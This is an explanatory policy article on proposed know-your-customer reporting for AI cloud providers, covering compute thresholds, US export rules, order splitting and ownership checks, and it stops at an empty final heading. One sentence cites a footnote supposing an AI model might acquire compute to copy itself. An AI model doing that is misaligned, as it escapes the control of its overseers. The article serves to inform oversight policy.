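# Reporting of high-risk customers by AI computing providers, and the government unit to enforce it

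## The proposal and the terms it depends on

Know-your-customer reporting for AI computing is a proposed regulation for companies that rent out the computing power used for advanced AI. These companies would have to verify the identities of their largest customers, keep records on them, and report to the government any customer who fits its definition of high-risk. A government unit would receive the reports and penalize companies that failed to make them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) developed the idea for the United States and borrowed much of it from banks' anti-money-laundering rules. The US government has since adopted some related rules, the latest in November 2026, but the reporting duty is not law.

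### One order for chips

Suppose a company asks to rent 4,000 AI chips from a US cloud provider for three months. The company registered in Singapore eight months ago, has no products, and there is no public record of its investors. What the provider must find out today depends mostly on where the chips are.

A provider has to find out little about customers in the United States beyond what sanctions law and its own commercial interest require. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) reports that cloud companies told the Department of Commerce they collect no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally ask for an email address and a means of payment. An order this big would get a closer look. Egan and Heim point out that such orders run to tens of millions of dollars, that customers usually negotiate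 them with a sales team, and that the provider may already run some checks to make sure it will be paid. But a credit check need not show who owns the customer or what the chips are for.

Since November 19, 2026, a provider whose chips are in a data center abroad has had to determine whether the customer, or the company at the top of its ownership chain, has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. If so, the arrangement needs a government license when the computing power exceeds a threshold that 4,000 recent chips would easily pass. The rule has no exception for foreign data centers that US companies run, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

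Under the Egan and Heim scheme, the provider would ask every customer of this size, American or foreign, the same questions. It would record the company's proof of incorporation, directors, ultimate owners and stated purpose for the project, and check these against government registries. Then it would compare the file with the high-risk profile. Egan and Heim suggest an unclear source of funding as one possible risk factor, so the Singapore company could match the profile even if all its documents were genuine. If the provider reviewed the match and confirmed it, it would file a report, and officials might learn for the first time that the company existed and was about to train a large model.

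### The terms

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes so much compute that most developers rent it. According to Egan and Heim, training compute grew by a factor of 55 million between 2010 and 2023. A compute provider is a company, usually a cloud company, that gives others access to compute. US rules use the category infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means renting out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the world IaaS market when Allison and Triolo (2024) described the field in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*. Egan and Heim leave open whether a company that trains models on its own chips should also count as a provider.

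A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works, and a total of FLOP measures how much computation a project has used. Suppose each of the 4,000 chips can do 10^15 operations a second and the customer keeps them 40 percent busy for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

4,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

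Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they already know how many chips a customer used, of what type and for how long. They may have to estimate the 40 percent utilization rate. The total also overstates the compute used to train any one model, because developers spend compute on trial runs too. Egan and Heim estimate that a project may use two to four times as much compute as the training itself. A count from billing data is therefore closer to an upper limit than a measurement, but it may be enough to decide which customers to question.

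Know-your-customer, or KYC, is a bank's duty to identify its customers, verify their identities, and keep watching for signs of risk. Much of the work is finding the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even if someone else's name is on its papers. The US Treasury counts anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. Banks must also report suspicious activity to the government, which is the duty that Egan and Heim's high-risk reports most resemble.

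Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain goods, software or technology may go abroad. The controls that matter for AI chips are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces. BIS keeps an Entity List of named organizations that nobody may supply with controlled items without a license. Country Group D:5 is a list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarizes guidance of May 2026 in which BIS confirmed that the license requirement for advanced chips covers subsidiaries of companies from D:5 countries, wherever those subsidiaries are registered or operate. If the Singapore company had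 a parent in Shanghai, an exporter would need a license to ship it the chips.

BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside the EAR because the supplier ships nothing to the user, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips therefore appeared free to rent them in a third country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this gap with the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as leading importers of AI chips, although smuggling from those countries into China would produce much the same trade figures.

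### What Egan and Heim proposed

The 2023 proposal aimed to close that gap and to let the government see who is developing frontier AI. Egan and Heim use "frontier AI" to mean highly capable general-purpose models that could have dangerous abilities, such as helping a non-expert design a biological weapon. More compute has typically meant more capability, so the largest compute customers are roughly the developers that officials most need to talk to. A list of these customers could help the government get early warning of a jump in capability, check whether companies keep their voluntary safety commitments, and learn more about frontier AI. Egan and Heim also mention in a footnote that an AI model might try to acquire compute to copy itself, which a check that the customer is a real legal entity might stop.

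The two aims, a census of frontier developers and export control, involve somewhat different customers. The census includes famous American companies that nobody suspects of anything, while export control requires finding a few customers with something to hide. The same identity checks can serve both, but the reporting is geared more toward export control, because most of the risk factors that Egan and Heim suggest for the profile concern ties to particular foreign countries or names on a sanctions or export list. Neither aim covers small specialized models, some of which already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. Egan and Heim leave those to other safeguards, since a threshold low enough to catch them would overwhelm officials with information.

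The proposal has four parts. The government sets a threshold in total FLOP, initially about the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, and revises it as training methods and risks change. Compute providers verify customers above the threshold, keep records, watch for fraud and report high-risk cases. A new unit in the Department of Commerce designs the rules with industry and enforces them. Finally, the United States tries to persuade other countries to adopt matching rules, because customers could otherwise avoid the checks by switching to a provider that doesn't make them.

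A July 2023 bill in Congress proposed a simpler approach, forbidding support for remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. Egan and Heim argued against such a blanket ban. Once a chip has gone abroad, the United States cannot take it back or control its use, and many small shipments can add up to a large cluster that US officials cannot see. Access to rented compute ends with the rental, and the provider knows how much each customer is using and can cut off access at any time. A regulator can therefore leave small users alone and act on large ones. A ban would give up this control. Egan and Heim also expected that US cloud companies and chipmakers would lose business under a ban, while Chinese customers built their own capacity or rented elsewhere.

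One weakness of this argument is that a customer who has finished training a model keeps it even if the provider then ends the rental. Monitoring is better than a ban only if someone notices the problem in time, and Egan and Heim concede that providers cannot always tell what a customer is doing, because confidentiality terms and sometimes the hardware prevent them from seeing the customer's data. Their other argument, that any control on cloud access requires providers to know who their customers are, seems stronger. Even a ban on Chinese customers requires a provider to know which of its customers are Chinese.

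Brad Smith of Microsoft had already called for checks modeled on KYC, and the company asked for a KYC program in its report *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. Support from one of the largest providers is some evidence that large providers could carry out the duty. Egan and Heim saw it as goodwill worth using, but they also warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry ends up steering its own regulator, and wanted outside experts involved to guard against it.

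### Recording, reporting, refusing and licensing

Debates about KYC for compute often conflate four duties that affect customers very differently. The rule that the Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), separates most of them, which makes it a convenient guide.

Keeping records means that the provider collects, verifies and stores information on a customer. The provider normally shares the file only when officials ask for it. The 2024 rule would have required providers to keep files on foreign customers for at least two years after an account was closed or last used.

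Reporting a customer means sending the government a filing about that customer without being asked. Commerce's 2024 rule would have given a provider 15 days to report a transaction after learning that the transaction could allow a foreign customer to train a large model with potential for cyberattacks. Such a report is not an accusation, and the customer can keep using the service. The rule would have covered every foreign customer training a model of that kind, whereas Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal would have providers report customers, foreign or American, who fit a risk profile.

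Refusing service means turning a customer away or cutting one off. The 2024 rule would have let the Secretary of Commerce order this for particular foreign persons or whole jurisdictions, after an investigation and a written finding that they were using US cloud services for malicious cyber activity. Providers would then have had 180 days to comply. The Singapore company wants its chips for three months, so it could have trained its model and left long before such an order took effect.

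A license requirement reverses the default, so a transaction may not go ahead until the party that wants it has applied and the government has agreed. The Bureau of Industry and Security has some discretion over applications. In January, for example, it adopted a policy of deciding case by case, under certain conditions, on applications to send chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

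A provider might hold detailed records on the Singapore company and have no reason to report it, or might report it and keep serving it for years. The duties to keep records, report and refuse service are easy to confuse because a single fact can trigger several of them. Egan and Heim treat being on the Entity List as a possible reason to report a customer, and they also want BIS to amend the EAR so that listed companies need a license to get above-threshold compute. A provider that found a listed company among its customers would have to file a report and, if there was no license, refuse to supply that compute.

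### What is law today

US action began in January 2021, after the SolarWinds hack, when President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. Commerce proposed those rules in January 2024 and added the reports on AI training that President Biden had ordered in October 2023. In January 2025 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule. On November 19, 2026, BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule and put its rule on remote access to GPUs into effect (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

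Little of the 2023 proposal has come through this sequence intact.

| Part of the 2023 proposal | Position in US law, December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Threshold in total FLOP per customer | Not adopted. The remote-access rule has a threshold, but it measures the capacity of the chips and counts only compute for companies from Macau and D:5 countries. |
| Identifying large customers and keeping records | No general duty. Chip exporters are responsible for looking into the customers of foreign data centers. |
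| Reporting customers who fit a high-risk profile | Not adopted. |
| License before an Entity List company gets above-threshold compute | Adopted in a different form. The license depends on where the customer or its parent has its headquarters, and it covers chips abroad. |
| New unit in the Department of Commerce | Not adopted. BIS runs the export rules. |
| Matching rules in other countries | The United States relies on its own worldwide chip controls. |

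The 2024 proposal would have filled much of the second row, at least for foreign customers, but it appears never to have become final; AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. BIS instead reaches the cloud company through its suppliers. It expects an exporter to obtain and keep records of the checks that a foreign data center makes on its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data center will not provide enough information, that is a red flag, a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before going ahead.

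According to WilmerHale, the license requirement applies to hardware going to a foreign country. If the Singapore company had a parent in Shanghai, the remote-access rule would cover its rental of the 4,000 chips in Malaysia, but apparently not in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS clear authority over remote access, has not become law.

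## Deciding which providers and customers are covered

A KYC scheme for compute needs a trigger that identifies the few customers worth checking. The trigger could be total computation, as Egan and Heim propose, or chip capacity, as in the US remote-access rule. It could also be spending or chip type, which would be simpler to run. Each of the four triggers picks out different customers.

### Four possible triggers

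The total computation is a product of four numbers:

FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

The only figure missing from the provider's bills is utilization, the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer's software achieves. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to get it. The provider can assume a typical figure or estimate one from counters on the chips, power consumption and traffic between machines. The second method is more accurate, but only some providers collect all of this data.

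The assumed utilization figure can decide whether a customer is covered. At 40 percent utilization, the Singapore company's order came to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Counted at peak speed, it comes to 3.1 × 10^25. Egan and Heim suggest starting with a threshold equal to the compute used to train GPT-4, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates at 2.1 × 10^25. The company would therefore exceed the threshold only if its order were counted at peak speed. A rule needs to specify which utilization figure providers should use, even if that figure is crude.

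The rule also needs to specify the number format. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. A customer who switched to 8-bit training could appear to use about twice as much compute on the same chips.

Capacity avoids both problems. The US measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the bit length and roughly doubles the speed, so TPP barely changes. The provider can work out a customer's TPP from the order, before the customer has run anything. But TPP ignores time, so a company that rents a thousand H100s for a weekend has the same TPP as one that keeps them for three years. TPP is also a poor guide to how well chips run finished models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart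 (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that gains in that kind of work can be much larger than raw speed suggests.

Spending is the easiest thing to measure, but the amount of compute it buys keeps changing. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites Epoch AI figures showing that AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023. If rental prices followed, a spending limit set in late 2023 would allow more than three times as much compute by late 2026. A provider that has invested in its customer also has some freedom over the price it charges. And unless the rule counted only spending on AI chips, it would cover companies that mainly rent storage.

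Chip type is useful mainly as a first filter. It excludes most cloud customers, because they never rent an advanced AI chip. But a rule based on chip type alone would cover a student who rents one H100 for an afternoon, as well as some graphics and scientific work unrelated to AI.

The table compares four orders for H100s, assuming 40 percent utilization and a price of $5 per chip-hour for each. The price comes from the cost estimate in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023).

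| Order | Capacity in TPP | Total FLOP | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 758 chips for 90 days | 12 million | 2.3 × 10^24 | $8 million |
| 4,000 chips for 90 days | 63 million | 1.2 × 10^25 | $43 million |
| 2,000 chips for two years, to run a chatbot | 32 million | 5.0 × 10^25 | $175 million |
| 48,000 chips for 60 days | 760 million | 9.8 × 10^25 | $346 million |

The last order is Heim and Egan's example of a training run of about 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. (Heim and colleagues say 10^26 FLOP requires 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. The formula gives 1.6 × 10^26 for that, so they probably meant 60 days.) The chatbot company uses four times as much compute as the Singapore company, but it has half the capacity and does no training. A regulator looking for frontier developers would therefore want the Singapore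 company ranked first, while ranking by total FLOP or spending puts the chatbot company first.

### Capacity limits and training totals

The first row of the table is the limit in the remote-access rule. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, and 12,000,000 TPP is about 758 chips. National Law Review gets the same number, and works out that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 B300s would exceed the limit. Over 90 days at 40 percent utilization, the H100s would perform

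758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

At that rate they would need about ten and a half years to reach 10^26. Reaching it in 60 days would take a cluster about 63 times as large.

A customer at the capacity limit is therefore nowhere near frontier training, but the limit restricts useful mid-sized work as well as frontier work. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V2 model, which 758 H100s could do in about 39 days. Restricting such work may be what a government wants if it is trying to hold back a rival country's AI industry, but the limit is much too low for finding frontier developers. It would also include large users of AI who pose no obvious danger, and the Bureau of Industry and Security seems to have noticed this. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue*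 (2026) describes an exclusion for commercial recommender systems, such as those that retailers and social-media platforms use, provided they contain no generative models.

A threshold of 10^26 total FLOP has the opposite fault, because it would not cover a company with 758 H100s for a decade. A lifetime total would also eventually cover that company just because it had been a customer for a long time, so the rule should count FLOP over a fixed period, such as the past 12 months.

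Measuring both a customer's computing capacity and the total computation it uses works better than measuring either alone. Biden's order, since revoked, asked for reports on training runs above 10^26 operations, and separately on computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, about the capacity of 100,000 H100s. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate both measures for each customer, because a customer might train part of a model with one provider and then continue with another. Each provider would then see a customer with an unusually large cluster, even though neither would see a large total.

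### Counting compute as customers use it

Most large customers agree in advance on how much computing they will use, so the provider can check them before the contract starts. For the rest, Egan and Heim propose that the provider keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and get warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. The provider should start identity checks before the customer reaches the threshold, and cut off access if the checks are still incomplete when the customer reaches it.

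The larger a customer's cluster, the less time the warnings give. With a threshold of 10^26, a customer running 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization would reach the first warning, at 50 percent of the threshold, after about 146 days. It would take 58 days to get from the second warning, at 80 percent, to the threshold. A customer with 48,000 H100s would get from the second warning to the threshold in 12 days, and tracing the owners of a foreign company could easily take longer. Because very large clusters matter most, a provider would do better to check customers on the day they reserve one. The two warnings seem reasonable for customers who grow slowly.

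The AI Diffusion Rule also required notice of some shipments below its licensing limit. A recipient could get up to 26,900,000 TPP of advanced chips a year without a license, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). JD Supra adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security had to be notified before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more. This threshold is about 200 H100s, or 12 percent of the yearly limit, so officials would have heard about many recipients long before they approached the limit.

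### Are there really two groups of customers?

Egan and Heim expected warnings to be rare. They thought most customers would use far less computing power than the threshold and a few would use far more, because frontier training costs so much more than other AI work. If so, the exact threshold would hardly matter.

The evidence on individual models doesn't fit this very well. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it could not rule out. It estimated training compute for 25 of the 33, and 17 of those, including GPT-4 itself, are within a factor of two of the GPT-4 estimate. Some of this clustering arises because the list starts at 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of about two on average. Still, a threshold at GPT-4's estimated training compute would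 have fallen among many models with similar compute.

A threshold of 10^26 does somewhat better. Only two of the estimates are above it, those for xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Another four are between 50 and 80 percent of it, so the warning range would have held more models than the range above the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) describes the historical pattern as heavy-tailed, meaning that a few models are near the frontier and the number rises steadily at lower levels of compute. Such a distribution has no natural gap in which to put a threshold.

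The same report projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, though plausibly as few as 10 or as many as 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Growth on that scale would turn a check on a handful of companies into a routine process unless the government kept raising the threshold. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, which also suggests that more models will pass any fixed threshold.

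More recent evidence complicates the case for raising the threshold. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure reportedly includes reinforcement learning, and worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be able to produce dangerous capabilities. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the disclosure only covers "most" of them. Even so, a developer could apparently have trained a model near the 2026 frontier and stayed under the best-known threshold. Egan and Heim anticipated this kind of problem and wanted the threshold to go down as well as up. It is difficult to set because growth in the number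 of large models is a reason to raise it, while better training methods are a reason to lower it.

The two-group expectation may be more accurate for customers than for models. A leading developer trains several models a year, does many trial runs, and serves its models to the public, so its yearly total with a provider is probably many times the compute used to train any one model. Anthropic would almost certainly be far above 10^26 as a customer, however much compute its individual models used. A smaller company that trains one very capable model and does little else is harder to place.

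Counting all the compute a customer uses will cover companies with popular products, like the chatbot company in the table, because most AI compute now goes to inference, the running of finished models, rather than training. Heffernan puts inference at roughly two-thirds of AI compute in 2026. To exclude these companies, the provider would have to tell inference from training. Heim and Egan suggest looking at network traffic. Training keeps thousands of chips exchanging data with one another and sends little outside the cluster, while inference sends a steady flow of small replies to many addresses and often dips at night.

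Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference. The model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. Producing the attempts is technically inference, and much of it can run on separate groups of chips, so a provider that excluded everything resembling inference could exclude a good part of the training. It seems safer to count all use of AI chips toward the threshold and let a company with an ordinary product explain its use, which takes one conversation and some paperwork.

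### Adding up accounts and providers

Big customers often use several clouds at once. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. Customers can have ordinary reasons for this, such as price and the shortage of chips. But if a company uses 40 percent of the threshold with each of three providers, its total is 20 percent over the threshold, and no provider has received even the first warning.

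Some customers would split their orders to stay below the reporting threshold. Banks call this structuring. When US law required them to report cash transactions above $10,000, people began to make several smaller ones instead. Frontier developers would find splitting harder because they want their chips in one large, tightly connected cluster. It is easier for reinforcement learning and other work that doesn't need such a cluster.

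The first safeguard is to define the customer broadly. A rule can treat all companies under the same ultimate parent as one customer and count all their accounts together, including access through an intermediary. The remote-access rule already does some of this. According to National Law Review, it counts direct and indirect access and adds up capacity across "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads. A rule can also forbid splitting to avoid a check, as US banking law does, so that the regulator can punish someone who divides an order this way even if each part is below the threshold.

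A broad definition helps only if the provider can tell that two accounts belong together. Egan and Heim would make each provider responsible for its own fraud detection. They expect that most providers already look for customers who open several accounts to get around the provider's terms. Providers can compare payment details, billing addresses, internet addresses and device identifiers. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of this information but can hardly alter the records of which chips they used and for how long. If two accounts with unrelated names always rent the same hardware, and one starts as the other stops, they may deserve a closer look.

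None of this lets one provider see a customer's use of other providers. The customer knows its own total, and the AI Diffusion Rule relied on this by requiring a recipient to notify the government when it reached the yearly limit across all its suppliers. A KYC rule could likewise require customers to declare their use of other providers. Honest companies would find this easy, and the regulator could at least prosecute false declarations.

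Heim and Egan also propose monitoring compute below the threshold. Every six months, providers would tell the Department of Commerce how much compute they had contracted to each region. A sharp rise in small orders from China might mean that developers were splitting their work, or that they were renting compute abroad for minor jobs to free their own chips for training. Since this information would go only to the government, it should raise fewer antitrust concerns. But a few split orders would be hard to detect, because if capacity doubles every nine months, growth of almost 60 percent in half a year is normal.

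### Antitrust and private set intersection

Providers could find shared customers directly by comparing lists. But they are competitors, and knowing who buys how much from whom would help them divide up customers or coordinate prices. US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges. Regulators were already watching this market; in January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers.

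Egan and Heim find some reassurance in cybersecurity, where the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission have stated that a well-designed scheme for sharing information on threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The comparison is limited because a cyber-threat notice mostly describes an attack, while a list of large compute customers is commercially valuable in itself. Egan and Heim's further recommendation of either published guidance from the two agencies for this particular case or protection in a statute therefore looks necessary.

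They also suggest private set intersection, a method that lets two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. One version scrambles each name twice, once with each provider's secret number. Suppose provider A has two large customers, Birch and Cobalt, and provider B has Cobalt and Dune. A public formula turns Birch into 4, Cobalt into 9 and Dune into 7. A's secret number is 3 and B's is 5. To scramble a customer's number, a provider raises it to the power of its secret number, divides the result by 23 and keeps the remainder.

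| Customer | Number | After its own provider's secret | After both secrets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birch (A) | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Cobalt (A) | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| Cobalt (B) | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Dune (B) | 7 | 17 | 14 |

A sends 18 and 16 to B, which scrambles them again and returns 3 and 6. B sends 8 and 17 to A, which turns them into 6 and 14. The only number on both final lists is 6, so A knows that Cobalt is also a customer of B. Cobalt ends up as 6 on both sides because the order in which the secrets are applied makes no difference, since (9^3)^5 and (9^5)^3 are both 9^15. A sees Dune only as 17 and 14, and cannot recover the name without B's secret. With numbers this small, A could try every possible secret, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

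The method has limits that better cryptography would not remove. It finds a match only if both providers hold the customer under the same identifier, such as a tax number, so it would not match two shell companies with the same owner. A provider could also add a rival's suspected customers to its own list to find out whether they are on the rival's. The results depend on which customers are listed. If providers list only customers above 50 percent of the threshold, a company with 40 percent at each of three providers never appears. A lower cutoff would find it, but would mean comparing many more customers who have done nothing unusual.

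Someone also has to add up Cobalt's usage after a match, and the government is a better choice for this than either of the competing providers. It may then be simpler for each provider to report its larger customers to the government, with a common identifier, and let officials do all the matching. Private set intersection would be useful mainly where the law or public distrust prevents the government from holding such a list.

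### In-house compute, small clouds and marketplaces

Some of the largest AI developers rent hardly any computing power. Google trains on its own chips, and Heim and colleagues cite Meta as a company that provides compute mostly to itself. A scheme limited to cloud rentals would have missed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly twice the estimate for GPT-4. It would also give developers a reason to buy chips instead of renting them, the opposite of what Egan and Heim want.

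For these reasons Heim and colleagues think that a company should not escape the rules by calling its use internal. Their argument is strong if the aim is to identify every frontier developer, but weaker for export control, because a company already knows its own identity. Most of the KYC duty makes no sense for in-house compute. It is still useful for the company to record how much compute each large project uses and to report to the government when a project passes the threshold. Heim and colleagues point out that a company has an unusually strong incentive to report falsely on itself or on a developer in which it has a large stake, so they want more outside scrutiny in such cases. Egan and Heim expect that the government would need additional legal authority to cover in-house use.

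Small GPU clouds could be exempt from the full duty, which Egan and Heim would apply only to providers with enough chips for a customer to pass the threshold. A cloud with 2,000 H100s would need about four years to perform 10^26 FLOP, even if one customer rented everything. Yet its capacity is 32 million TPP, well above the limit in the remote-access rule, and a customer who wanted to split work among many providers might choose a cloud of this size. But the full duty would cost a small firm a larger share of its revenue than it would cost Amazon.

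Egan and Heim suggest a tiered system that could handle this, with light identity checks for all IaaS customers and full checks for those above the frontier threshold. A small cloud might then only have to verify who its customers are, keep its billing records and report any customer who rents more than a set amount of capacity.

Marketplaces, which match customers with many separate chip owners, are harder to cover because the marketplace may own no chips and each owner may see only a small part of an order. The reporting duty should probably fall on whoever bills the customer and can end its access, since that party can see the whole order and act on it. Marketplaces are not an urgent concern for large conventional training runs, which need fast connections between chips and so have little use for scattered ones. Scattered chips are better suited to inference and some reinforcement learning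 work.

Heim and colleagues' definition of a compute provider excludes companies that only sell access to finished models. Their customers can send questions to a model but cannot run their own training programs on the chips. Such a company may well rent a large amount of computing from another company's cloud, in which case it would count as a customer of that provider.

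## What providers record about their customers

When a customer reaches the threshold, the provider opens a file on it. Egan and Heim listed what the file could contain, as a starting point for talks with providers. A clerk can check some entries against a public registry in a few minutes, but others, such as the intended use of the chips, depend largely on the customer's word.

### Legal identity and directors

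The file starts with the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, articles of association and a unique identifier such as a tax number. The provider compares these with the registry in the country where the company registered. This catches a customer who has invented a company, and the identifier can link the same company's accounts across providers. The check does little against a real company that is hiding something, so the Singapore company would pass.

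Egan and Heim would have providers record details of a customer's owners and key personnel, including directors, board members and senior managers. These details are each person's full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identification number. Many people share a name with someone on a sanctions list, and a date of birth often settles whether they are the same person. The provider can check passports against the registry's list of directors, although many registries don't list senior managers.

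Records of a company's directors are meant to identify people who run it without owning it, such as a director who also works for a foreign military laboratory. But the named director may have no real role. Singapore, for example, requires every company to have a director who lives there, and local firms supply one for a fee.

Egan and Heim expect customers to have most of this information ready because their banks already ask for it. That seems right for established companies. If a customer struggles to produce its own articles of association, the provider can treat that as a possible warning sign.

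### Beneficial owners

A dishonest customer will probably try hardest to mislead the provider about who owns it. Egan and Heim use the Treasury's test of 25 percent ownership or substantial control. US export rules also use a 50 percent ownership test to determine whether a company is subject to the same restrictions as its owners. The two tests can lead to quite different conclusions about the same company.

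Suppose the Singapore company has these owners:

- its founder, with 30 percent
- five small investors, with 4 percent each
- a holding company in the Cayman Islands, with 50 percent

A Shanghai chipmaker on the Entity List owns half of the holding company, and a businesswoman in Dubai owns the other half.

The 25 percent test applies only to people. The founder meets it with 30 percent, and so does the businesswoman, who owns half of a half, or exactly 25 percent. The chipmaker's share is also 25 percent, but it is not a person. If it has thousands of shareholders, none of them comes near 25 percent of the Singapore company, and the list of beneficial owners could leave out the chipmaker. One of its executives might count as having substantial control, but only if the provider found out. A provider should therefore record every company in the chain as well as the people at the end of it.

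The 50 percent test comes from the Affiliates Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in September 2025. It extends the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign company in which listed companies own at least 50 percent. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the stakes of different listed owners are added together, so stakes of 30 and 20 percent are enough, and that coverage passes down through intermediate companies. In the example, the rule covers the holding company because the chipmaker owns half of it. The holding company's 50 percent stake in the Singapore company then counts in full, so the rule also covers the Singapore company, even though the chipmaker's indirect share of it is only 25 percent.

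If the chipmaker sold 1 percent of the holding company to a friend, the rule would cover neither company. The test is ownership, not control, so the chipmaker could keep the right to appoint the board. National Law Review notes that such ties may still need closer review. The rule also excludes US companies, whoever owns them.

A provider will often know that a listed company has a stake in a customer without knowing its size. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* explains that under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a foreign company, but not how much, must find out or apply for a license. A KYC scheme could copy this requirement, since otherwise a provider would be better off not asking about the size of the stake.

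BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports. On November 9, 2026, BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again, and its future may depend more on the trade talks than on how well it works. A provider setting up ownership checks now would still be wise to collect the percentages.

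The remote-access rule of November 2026 uses another test, which two law firms describe in different ways. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in a restricted country. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also includes companies that individuals or entities in those countries own or control. The difference could matter for the Singapore company, because two owners split the holding company equally and neither is obviously the parent.

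### Shell companies and the loss of a registry

A percentage test for ownership doesn't work if the names are false. Five cousins who each own 20 percent all fall below a 25 percent threshold, and a listed shareholder may be holding the shares for someone else.

Egan and Heim expected some help with this from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives banks' reports on suspicious activity. From January 2024, companies registered in the United States were to tell FinCEN who ultimately owned or controlled them. But in March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state still had to report, and they could leave out any owners who were US persons.

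This matters most for American shell companies. If the Shanghai chipmaker set up a Delaware company to rent chips, that company would not have to report its owners to FinCEN, and the Affiliates Rule would not cover it even when in force. Cloud companies could not have searched FinCEN's registry anyway, because the law gave access only to government agencies and, with the customer's consent, to banks. The change therefore mainly affects officials, who would otherwise have had a separate list of owners to compare with the provider's records.

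Without the registry, the provider has to do more of the checking itself. Heim and colleagues point to enhanced due diligence in banking, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer or its owners. That would be excessive for someone renting one server, but a provider could easily afford it for the few customers above a frontier threshold. Egan and Heim add that officials could investigate some of these customers themselves. An occasional independent check seems worthwhile because the provider wants the sale.

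### Money and purpose

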